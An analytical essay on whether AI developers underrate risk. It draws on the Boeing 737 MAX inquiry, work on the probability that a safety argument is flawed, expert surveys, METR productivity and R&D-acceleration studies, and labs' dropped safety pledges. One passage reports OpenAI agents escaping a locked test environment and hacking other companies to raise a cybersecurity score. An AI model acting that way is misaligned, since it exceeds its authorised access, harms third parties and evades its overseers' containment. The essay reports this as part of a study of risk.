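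A crash estimate can depend heavily on how often pilots are assumed to recover from a software fault. As an invented example, suppose the software misfires on 1 flight in 100,000 and pilots fail to recover 1 time in 1,000. The chance of a crash is then 1 in 100 million per flight. If pilots fail half the time, the chance is 1 in 200,000, or 500 times higher, even though the software is just as reliable.

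The inquiries also examined who could have caught the error. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of a manufacturer's employees represent it in certifying aircraft. Four of these representatives at Boeing knew about the ten-second test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, according to a passage quoted in AirInsight. In 2013 one representative agreed not to emphasise that MCAS was a new function, because Boeing feared extra costs and training requirements. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) adds that competition from Airbus's A320neo led Boeing to cut costs and keep to its production schedule.

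The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report without Republicans, and its language is harsh. But the accident investigators and Boeing agree with its central finding about pilots. The investigators also partly blamed the FAA. Its guidance let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond quickly and didn't make clear how to allow for several alarms at once, so Boeing's optimism was partly standard industry practice.

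People investigated the MAX only after it had crashed, so we can't use it to estimate how often safety assessments understate risk. It is better evidence of how an assessment can stay wrong. Boeing had a test result that contradicted a crucial assumption, and the people who were supposed to represent the regulator worked for Boeing.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that any very small risk estimate has a built-in weakness. A report that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion has really estimated the chance *if its argument is sound*. The argument might rest on a bad theory, a model that leaves something out or a slip in the arithmetic. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

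P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The report supplies only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe given a sound argument. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001.

The estimated risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the report had put the risk at 1 in 100, the same doubts would hardly have changed the estimate.

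A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 seems too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers got the scrutiny that those in leading journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. In 1954, American physicists expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 megatons because they had neglected the reactions of one form of lithium.

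The formula also shows how little doubt it would have taken to undo the Shuttle managers' estimate. Suppose someone was 99 percent sure of their reasoning, and would otherwise have fallen back on the 1 in 50 failure rate of mature rockets:

0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00021.

That is about 1 in 4,800, or 21 times the managers' figure.

Ord and colleagues agree that a mistake can as easily make an ordinary probability estimate too high as too low. But when an estimate is one in a billion, almost any other figure is higher, so a mistake is more likely to have made it too low. Correcting a flaw can still lower an estimate, however. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists put the yearly chance that it would create a clump of exotic matter able to consume the Earth below 2 in a billion. Five years after it opened, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed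 a gap in the argument. It relied on the fact that the Earth and other bodies had survived similar natural collisions, but nobody would be around to observe a planet that hadn't. When they corrected for this, they got a limit below one in a trillion.

The weakest part of the method is P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that hardly anyone knows what value to give it, and the result depends almost entirely on that value. For a rocket, one can estimate it from the record of other rockets, but a new kind of hazard may have no such record. A critic can then make the risk look alarming, or an advocate can make it look trivial, by choosing a different number.

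Ord and colleagues recommend adding independent arguments for safety. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But if the same people wrote both arguments, or both rely on the same tests, one mistake could invalidate both, just as one tsunami disabled multiple generators at Fukushima.

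## Whether AI developers are more optimistic than other people

People who work on AI expect both more good and more harm from it than the public does. This makes them less clearly optimistic than the Shuttle managers, who thought their vehicle was far safer than its record showed.

### Hopes and fears

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Pew Research Center's 2024 surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. Among the experts, 56 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Only 15 percent of the experts felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 51 percent of the public.

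Pew drew its experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, and the figures describe only those who replied. Men were more hopeful than women, and the overall result implies that about three quarters of the experts were men. But this explains little of the gap between experts and the public, since 36 percent of female experts expected a positive effect, compared with 22 percent of men in the public.

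These experts include both academics and company staff. Sixty percent of those at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies. Of the survey's results, this gap is the closest to evidence that the labs are biased by optimism. It may reflect bias, but people who trust companies may also be more willing to work for them, and company staff may know of precautions that academics don't see.

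The Forecasting Research Institute has more recent figures from surveys of a panel of experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. The table combines results from its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which cover surveys from April to June 2026.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
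|---|---|---|---|
| Share expecting AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Median chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |

If fondness for their own work explained the experts' hopes, the superforecasters should have been less hopeful, since the institute picked them for past accuracy and not for working on AI. They were more hopeful instead, although there are only about 60 of them and their lead over the experts could be chance. (The public's 42 percent doesn't mean that Americans have warmed to AI since Pew's survey, because the institute drew largely on people who had been especially engaged in earlier research.)

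A simpler explanation is that experts expect AI to have larger effects than other people do, both good and bad. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 85 by 2100 if AI progresses slowly and 95 if it progresses rapidly. Rapid progress also raises the median expert's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, from 2 percent to 10 percent.

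Expert panels don't agree closely on how dangerous AI is. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study of 272 experts, participants judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of any major harm event by 2031 at roughly 16 percent (a quarter of 62 percent), even though their definition required only 50 deaths. Neither study alone is enough to establish the true risk against which to judge a lab's estimates.

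### Industry experts on the panel

The institute's experts include economists, computer scientists and policy specialists as well as people in the AI industry. *Introducing LEAP*, which covers the panel's first three surveys, compared these groups' answers to questions about AI progress and found significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons. Chance alone should produce about 20. The excess is small, and the comparisons overlap, so the researchers reasonably concluded that industry experts' forecasts didn't differ much from those of the other experts.

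However, only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked at one of five leading AI companies, too few to reveal a modest difference between lab staff and everyone else. The comparisons were also about how fast AI would advance, not how well safeguards would work.

Lab leaders expected much faster progress than the panel. In early 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted AI broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic about the pace of progress, while most other groups were too pessimistic.

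AI specialists also rated the danger from AI higher than generalist superforecasters did in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, where 169 people forecast existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Their later record didn't settle who was right. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found specialists and superforecasters about equally accurate overall on 38 shorter-term questions that resolved by mid-2025. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that participants had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. That somewhat weakens any low risk estimate that relied on AI advancing slowly.

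### What lab leaders and staff say about catastrophe

Amodei, who heads a leading AI lab, has put the chance of an AI disaster in the next few decades at 25 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes the disaster he had in mind as human extinction and compares his figure with its experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, which were 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050. The ratio between these figures is only a rough guide, because people who give such round numbers often mean to include bad outcomes short of extinction. Still, he seems far more worried than the typical expert.

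OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has long favoured rapid development, but grew more cautious in July 2026. That month OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later suggested that AI development might have to slow to give society time to adapt.

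A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research and that there was a real risk of losing the ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that work. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

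In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz relays a first-evening count of signatures, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

More than nine in ten employees had not signed the letter, and nobody knows how many of them disagreed with it, hadn't heard of it or didn't want to sign anything. The staff numbers also include people in jobs such as sales and recruitment. The letter is therefore good evidence that many senior researchers are worried, but poor evidence of what the average employee thinks.

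The statement also committed its signatories to very little. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that they asked for the ability to slow down, not for a pause, and that they disagree with each other. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", while a colleague signed but opposed stopping. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent could therefore sign as readily as someone who put it at 50 percent.

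In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the letter opens by describing a better future that "is not guaranteed". Soares thinks that if engineers disagreed this much about whether their bridge would collapse, it would be closed immediately. He has a point about the tone, but the mild wording probably allowed so many people to sign.

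The letter and the leaders' remarks rule out the simplest form of the optimism claim, that lab staff don't believe AI is dangerous. But staff who worry about AI in general could still be too confident about their own lab.

### High risk in general, low risk at home

A lab can rate AI very dangerous and its own present models safe without contradicting itself. Anthropic's risk reports cover models that exist now, while Amodei's 25 percent covers decades of stronger ones. If the chance of a catastrophe were only 0.1 percent this year and doubled every year, the chance over eight years would be about 23 percent.

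Staff at AI labs may also think that other labs are more dangerous than their own. Some of them can be right, but not all. Suppose that staff at five labs all see a 20 percent chance that at least one of the five will cause a catastrophe, and that each lab's staff put their own lab's chance at 1 percent. If all the 1 percent estimates were correct, the overall chance could be at most 5 percent. Either the staff are overestimating the overall risk, or staff at one or more labs are underestimating the risk from their own lab.

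This test avoids most of the statistical problems of comparative optimism surveys, but it requires numerical ratings, and Anthropic gives its ratings in words. The nearest real example is Cooper's survey, in which business owners gave their own firms much better odds of success than they gave similar firms.

A third way to reconcile the two beliefs is to argue that the danger will come whether or not one's own lab takes part. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that if the company paused alone, it would change who was in front but achieve much less than a coordinated pause. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers did so in a way that everyone could verify.

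A lab's decision to keep building doesn't show that it thinks the danger is small. Two labs might both be better off if both slowed down, but a lab that slows alone loses its lead and hardly reduces the danger. Each lab therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, even if both are frightened. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

But the argument for taking part depends on comparing the risk with and without the lab, which is very hard to check. Suppose a lab's leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent if they take part and 27 percent if they stay out, because a less careful rival would take their place. On those numbers, they should take part. If their presence in fact speeds up everyone else, and the true figures are 25 percent with them and 22 percent without them, they should stay out. An outsider who saw only the 25 percent estimate would think the leaders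 gloomy, even though they were too optimistic about how much good their own lab does, which is what matters for the decision. Leaders of several competing labs can each hold the flattering belief that theirs is the responsible one.

### Forecast, felt and measured speedup

A few studies have compared what technologists believed about their own work with what happened.

Google once let its employees bet on company matters in prediction markets. In these markets, a contract that costs 70 cents and pays $1 if an event happens implies a 70 percent chance of that event. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) found that prices in Google's markets were too optimistic, though they still beat the company's expert forecasters. More experienced traders bet against the optimism, which shrank over time. These bets predate today's AI models and weren't about catastrophes, but they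 show that staff at a successful technology company can be too optimistic even when they have a reason to be accurate.

METR's trial of AI coding tools in early 2025 comes closer to the labs' own work. Willison's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* describes how METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on software projects they already knew well. The programmers listed 246 tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Before starting, they predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent. Afterwards they thought it had cut their time by 20 percent, but it had actually increased it by 19 percent.

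The programmers' estimates were barely more accurate after they had done the work, perhaps because nobody does the same task both with and without AI and compares the times. Outside experts whom METR asked to forecast the result were also far too optimistic, even after learning how much experience the programmers had with AI. In Buehler's experiments on the planning fallacy, by contrast, observers expected students to finish later than they actually did. The programmers' mistake therefore seems to reflect a belief about AI that the outside experts shared, more than optimism about their own plans.

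The trial was small, and 56 percent of the programmers had never used the main tool, an AI code editor called Cursor. Willison suspects that they were still learning it. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, replied that earlier studies had found speedups among people with no more experience, and that at least five causes had probably contributed to the slowdown. Even if inexperience explains the slowdown, it does not explain why the programmers thought they were working faster.

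METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports changes in completion time, so a negative figure in the table means faster work.

| | Change in completion time with AI | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, 10 returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

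METR thinks AI probably did speed programmers up by early 2026, and by more than these figures suggest, because many of those who gained most had opted out of the study. Some refused to do half their work without AI for $50 an hour, a third of the earlier rate. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

An invented example shows how much withholding tasks from an experiment can change its result. A programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts five of them to two hours each and makes no difference to the rest, so the total falls from 100 hours to 60, a saving of 40 percent. If the programmer withholds four of the five tasks on which AI helps, the remaining six fall from 60 hours to 52, and the researchers measure a saving of only 13 percent. The second experiment therefore can't show whether programmers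 still overrate AI. The first trial isn't a measure of what current tools do.

### How much workers think AI helps them

As experiments became harder to run, METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median answers were that AI made them 3 times faster and their work 1.4 to 2 times more valuable, depending on how the value question was worded. Both can be true, because people use AI for jobs that would have taken too long by hand to be worth doing.

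Some of the answers were probably too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It found public work by only two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. The sample is also weak, since only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied.

METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. They knew about the first trial, and METR leans towards thinking this knowledge made their answers more accurate, but the staff may instead have overcorrected, or their work may have suited AI less well. If METR is right, people can become less optimistic simply by learning how wrong similar people have been.

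The best evidence from inside a frontier lab is a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff in March 2026. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and because of METR's findings. In a separate analysis, METR researcher Thomas Kwa estimates the gain at about two and a half times but notes that some colleagues disagree.

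People who work with AI seem to overrate it, mostly by overestimating what the models can do. This is dangerous mainly when a lab relies on models to do its safety work. Suppose a safety project would take 40 months without AI. A team that expects a fourfold speedup will plan for 10 months, but if the real speedup is two and a half times, the project will take 16. None of these studies measured whether staff overrate their safeguards.

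### What labs gain from hope and from alarm

A lab's public statements are harder to interpret than a programmer's estimate, because the lab has something to gain from them. Powerful models attract investors, customers and recruits, so a lab has reason to exaggerate what its models can do and how soon better ones will arrive. It also has reason to play down the harm its models could do, because customers and governments want them to be safe.

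Labs can also benefit from sounding alarmed. A lab that warns its next model may be too dangerous to release is also advertising how capable the model is. A lab that calls for a coordinated slowdown may want relief from an expensive race, or rules that its rivals would find harder to meet. Some opponents of the July letter dismissed such efforts as motivated by profit.

The profit motive can't explain all of the alarm, since warnings can hurt a company if governments believe them and restrict its product. The Forecasting Research Institute records that in June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A company that wanted only to look impressive could promote its models' skill at mathematics without mentioning the risk of extinction.

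The most convenient position for a lab is that future AI will be extremely dangerous and its own current models are safe. This makes the lab look powerful, responsible and fit to stay in business. But an honest, well-calibrated lab might take the same position, so taking it is not evidence of bias or deception.

Statements that go against a lab's interests are more informative, but fewer statements do so than it first appears. Anthropic had little to gain by calling its staff's fourfold estimate too high, since the correction makes its product look less impressive. OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had hacked other companies is harder to classify, because it made the safeguards look weak but the models look powerful.

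Individual employees have less to gain from publicity than their companies do. A first-day copy of the July letter in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The anonymous signatories could expect no personal credit, so their concern was probably sincere. But sincere people can be wrong. The programmers in METR's first trial were presumably sincere when they mistakenly reported that AI had made them faster.

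## How forecasts of AI progress and of safety work turned out

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve, while AI companies have delivered some safety work late and abandoned other plans. If both patterns are real, dangerous models will tend to arrive sooner than people expect, and the safeguards for them later. There is decent evidence that forecasters have underestimated AI progress, though most of those who did so didn't work at the labs. The evidence about safety work is much weaker.

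### Forecasts of what models could do

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, had professional forecasters compete for prize money by predicting the best scores AI would reach on four tests. One was MATH, a set of competition problems that his own group compiled, on which the top score was then 6.9 percent. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022, but the best model scored 50.3 percent (Steinhardt 2022, *AI Forecasting: One Year In*). On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, they expected 57 percent and the best model scored about 68. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions, so their forecasts were much too confident as well as too low.

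AI researchers probably didn't predict progress any better than the forecasters did. Steinhardt had thought the forecasters' predictions for MATH were too high, and in *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) he adds that the experts he spoke to had also guessed too low. But the miss looked bigger partly by luck, because the record MATH score came out on the day the forecasts fell due. If it had come out a day later, the forecasters would have looked far better, even though AI's abilities would have been the same.

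In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025. AI specialists gave it 8.6 percent. The institute found that superforecasters had given the actual outcomes on this and three other AI milestones an average probability of 9.7 percent, and specialists 24.6 percent.

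The specialists' higher expectations made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI, but less accurate on climate technology. Machines that pull carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 10,000 tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 320,000 tonnes among superforecasters and 600,000 among specialists. Specialists may therefore expect a lot of progress in their own field whether or not it occurs, and it happened to occur in AI.

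By the start of 2025, some forecasters had largely stopped underestimating AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 people, most of whom had worked on or studied AI. Their median forecast for the best model's score on a very hard mathematics test was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. They underestimated how well models would do on a set of hacking tasks and overestimated how well they would do at fixing a set of software bugs. They also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did.

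These forecasters were unusually bullish about AI, and half of them expected machines that could do every job better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. It took a group this bullish to get the test scores about right, and even they expected the leading labs to earn only about half of what they actually earned.

Lab leaders have more often erred the other way. In March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. For software in general, this was plainly too early, though Amodei later maintained that it had come true at Anthropic and some of its customers. Work at Anthropic has certainly changed. The company reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, much of it written by Claude. The forecast was much closer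 for Amodei's own company than for everyone else, which is the kind of error one would expect from the inside view.

Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, was further off. He wrote in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025.

Forecasts from early 2026 already look too low again. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human would take to do the software tasks that the model completes about half the time. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly above the existing trend. By early March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, expected more than 100 hours by December. That forecast may never be scored properly. The 12-hour estimate already had a range of 5 to 66 hours, because the test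 had so few tasks hard enough to challenge the model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that METR is finding capabilities harder to measure as they grow.

In the table, "too slow" means that AI advanced faster than the forecaster expected.

| Who and when | Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional forecasters, 2021 | 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | 50.3% | Too slow |
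| Professional forecasters, 2021 | 57.1% on MMLU by June 2022 | About 68% | Too slow |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold standard in July 2025 | Too slow |
| AI specialists, 2022 | 8.6% chance of the same | Gold standard in July 2025 | Too slow |
| Musk, March 2024 | AI smarter than any single human in 2025 | Not by any ordinary reading | Too fast |
| Survey of 421 people, for 2025 | 62% on hacking tasks | 82% | Too slow |
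| Survey of 421 people, for 2025 | 88% on software bugs | 80.9% | Too fast |
| Survey of 421 people, for 2025 | $16 billion annualised revenue at three labs | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | Roughly true at Anthropic, by his account | Too fast for software in general |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 | About 12 hours by early March | Probably too slow |

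### How much AI speeds up AI research

The pace of AI research matters more to a lab's risk than most of these tests do, because a lab whose models speed up its research has less time to prepare for the next models. The best evidence on that pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks going through Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees.

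METR relied partly on an index that combines many test scores into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to make a model) did not cause the acceleration.

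The number is less certain than it looks. Other reasonable analyses of the index give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. It also covers only well-specified tasks, the kind a computer can mark. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much on trust. Still, METR saw that evidence and estimated about two.

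A doubling is a bigger change than it sounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that progress comes from both better methods and more training compute, and that AI has sped up only the methods. Suppose the two normally contribute equally. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, research on methods must go three times as fast for the average to double: (1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 2. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed of research rises with the square root of labour, so

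overall pace = (1 + √labour) ÷ 2.

To double the overall pace of progress, AI would have to multiply the researchers' labour by nine. Cotra's own range is 4 to 9, which she raises to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster.

Hardly anyone outside the labs had forecast this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, and that METR's own team hadn't expected much acceleration. Greenblatt could still be right. If AI caused 80 percent of the increase, its share is 1.24x at a true pace of 1.3x, which is within his range, but 1.8x at METR's central estimate, which is well above it.

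Greenblatt's forecast wasn't careless, either. In the spring, METR's Thomas Kwa estimated the gain in Anthropic researchers' output at about two and a half times. Putting that figure into the formula above gives an overall pace of 1.29, almost exactly the top of Greenblatt's range. Outsiders also lacked the best data. Mowshowitz argues that the acceleration becomes clear only with the models Anthropic hadn't released. In his view, anyone who looked only at public models could reasonably have seen a single jump and otherwise no change of pace.

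In its public August risk report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR concluded the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thinks that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by July. The public wording erred towards slow progress, the opposite of what we would expect from a company that overrates its own technology.

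### Forecasters who changed their minds

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, became known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier again in April 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a lab would value above all its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the forecasters shortened their timelines slightly and felt "somewhat more confident" in them (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

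After METR published its assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its historical level. Their model had given that less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. All of them now think a lab will probably have AI researchers better than the best humans in 2027, unless the industry deliberately slows down. In August, even Kokotajlo had given this only a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR had also found no obvious bottleneck to stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

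The 4 percent forecast can be scored, and it was badly wrong if METR is right. The changes of date can't be scored until the event happens or fails to happen on time. Repeated revisions in one direction can still be a warning sign. Someone who expects to move a date earlier next month should move it today, so good forecasters should revise in either direction about equally often. Three revisions in a row towards earlier dates are only weak evidence of bias, because three revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time even if each direction were equally likely, and these forecasters had been moving their dates later the year before.

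Other forecasts have also moved earlier. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite surveys in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved up 13 years, to 2047, between one survey and the next. This suggests the researchers thought their earlier estimate was too late, but it can't show that the new one is right.

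### Plans for safety work

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products. Fortune reported the same month that the team had never received its promised share.

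Outsiders can rarely check a promise like that. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR reached any conclusion.

Superalignment's plan was to build an AI about as good at safety research as a human and have it do much of the remaining work, so part of OpenAI's safety schedule depended on progress in AI capabilities. In October 2025, Sam Altman announced a target for a related capability. He said OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026, but warned that it might fail completely. He gave no test for what would count as an intern, so whether a useful assistant that runs experiments on request would qualify depends on how strictly the term is read.

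Amodei's goal for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, has a similar problem. In April 2025 he wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. The deadline is weeks away if he meant the start of 2027, and a year later if he meant the end. Judging whether the goal was met would also require deciding what counts as "reliably" and how to count the problems that nobody has detected.

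Promises about documents are easier to check. xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised to finish it within three months, but took six. Anthropic met two of the goals on its safety roadmap by April 2026, though both were easy.

| Who and when | Plan | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | Solve core problems of superintelligence alignment in four years | Team broken up in May 2024 | Plan abandoned |
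| OpenAI, July 2023 | A fifth of secured computing power for that work | Never arrived, according to Fortune | Promise not kept |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Stronger safeguards before models that need them | In place in May 2025 | On time, with a narrower standard |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Pause training if safeguards fall behind | Unilateral pledge dropped in February 2026 | Policy changed |
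| OpenAI, December 2023 | Track persuasion as a catastrophic risk | Removed in April 2025 | Policy changed |
| xAI, February 2025 | Finish its safety framework in three months | Finished in six | Late |
| Amodei, April 2025 | Interpretability detects most model problems by 2027 | Deadline still ahead | Open |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | AI research intern by September 2026 | No agreed test | Can't be scored |
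| Anthropic, 2026 | Two early roadmap goals | Met by April 2026 | On time |

### Late delivery and changes of policy

A late safeguard and a dropped promise are evidence of different faults. A lab that plans ten months for a safeguard and takes fifteen has misjudged the work. If it cancels the safeguard after ten months, nobody finds out how long the work would have taken. We can therefore infer very little from Superalignment's end about whether four years was a realistic estimate. Leike's complaints were about priorities, and four years could still have been far too short.

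Anthropic's pause pledge is harder to classify. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to stop training stronger models if its safeguards fell behind. When it dropped the unilateral pledge, it argued that if careful developers stop alone, less careful ones will set the pace. That was equally true when it made the pledge in 2023, and the public record fits two explanations for the change. Anthropic had hoped other labs would adopt similar rules, so the original pledge may have rested on optimism about competitors. Or the company may simply have found the promise inconvenient once keeping it might require a sacrifice.

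A lab that drops a pledge to pause may still pause. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in August 2026. In November, Anthropic delayed training its next model over safety concerns, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), nine months after dropping its commitment to such pauses. The pledge had given outsiders a way to predict a pause and grounds to complain if it didn't happen.

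A lab can also avoid being late by changing what it has to deliver. Anthropic switched on its stronger safeguards in May 2025, on the day it released the first model it thought might need them. About a week earlier, it had narrowed the matching security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. I would still count the safeguards as mostly on time, because real filters against misuse were in place, but I would record the narrowed standard alongside the date.

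### Whether the errors run in opposite directions

Forecasters in the capability contests fairly clearly underestimated AI progress. Leaving aside a test of robustness, the 2021 contest, the 2022 tournament and the 2025 survey scored twelve forecasts of AI performance on tests and competitions, and AI beat the forecast in eleven. If each forecast had been equally likely to be too high or too low, AI would have beaten at least eleven of the twelve about 0.3 percent of the time. Two of the eleven were so close that they are better counted as correct. Without them, AI beat nine of ten forecasts, and the chance of it beating at least that many would still be only about 1 percent.

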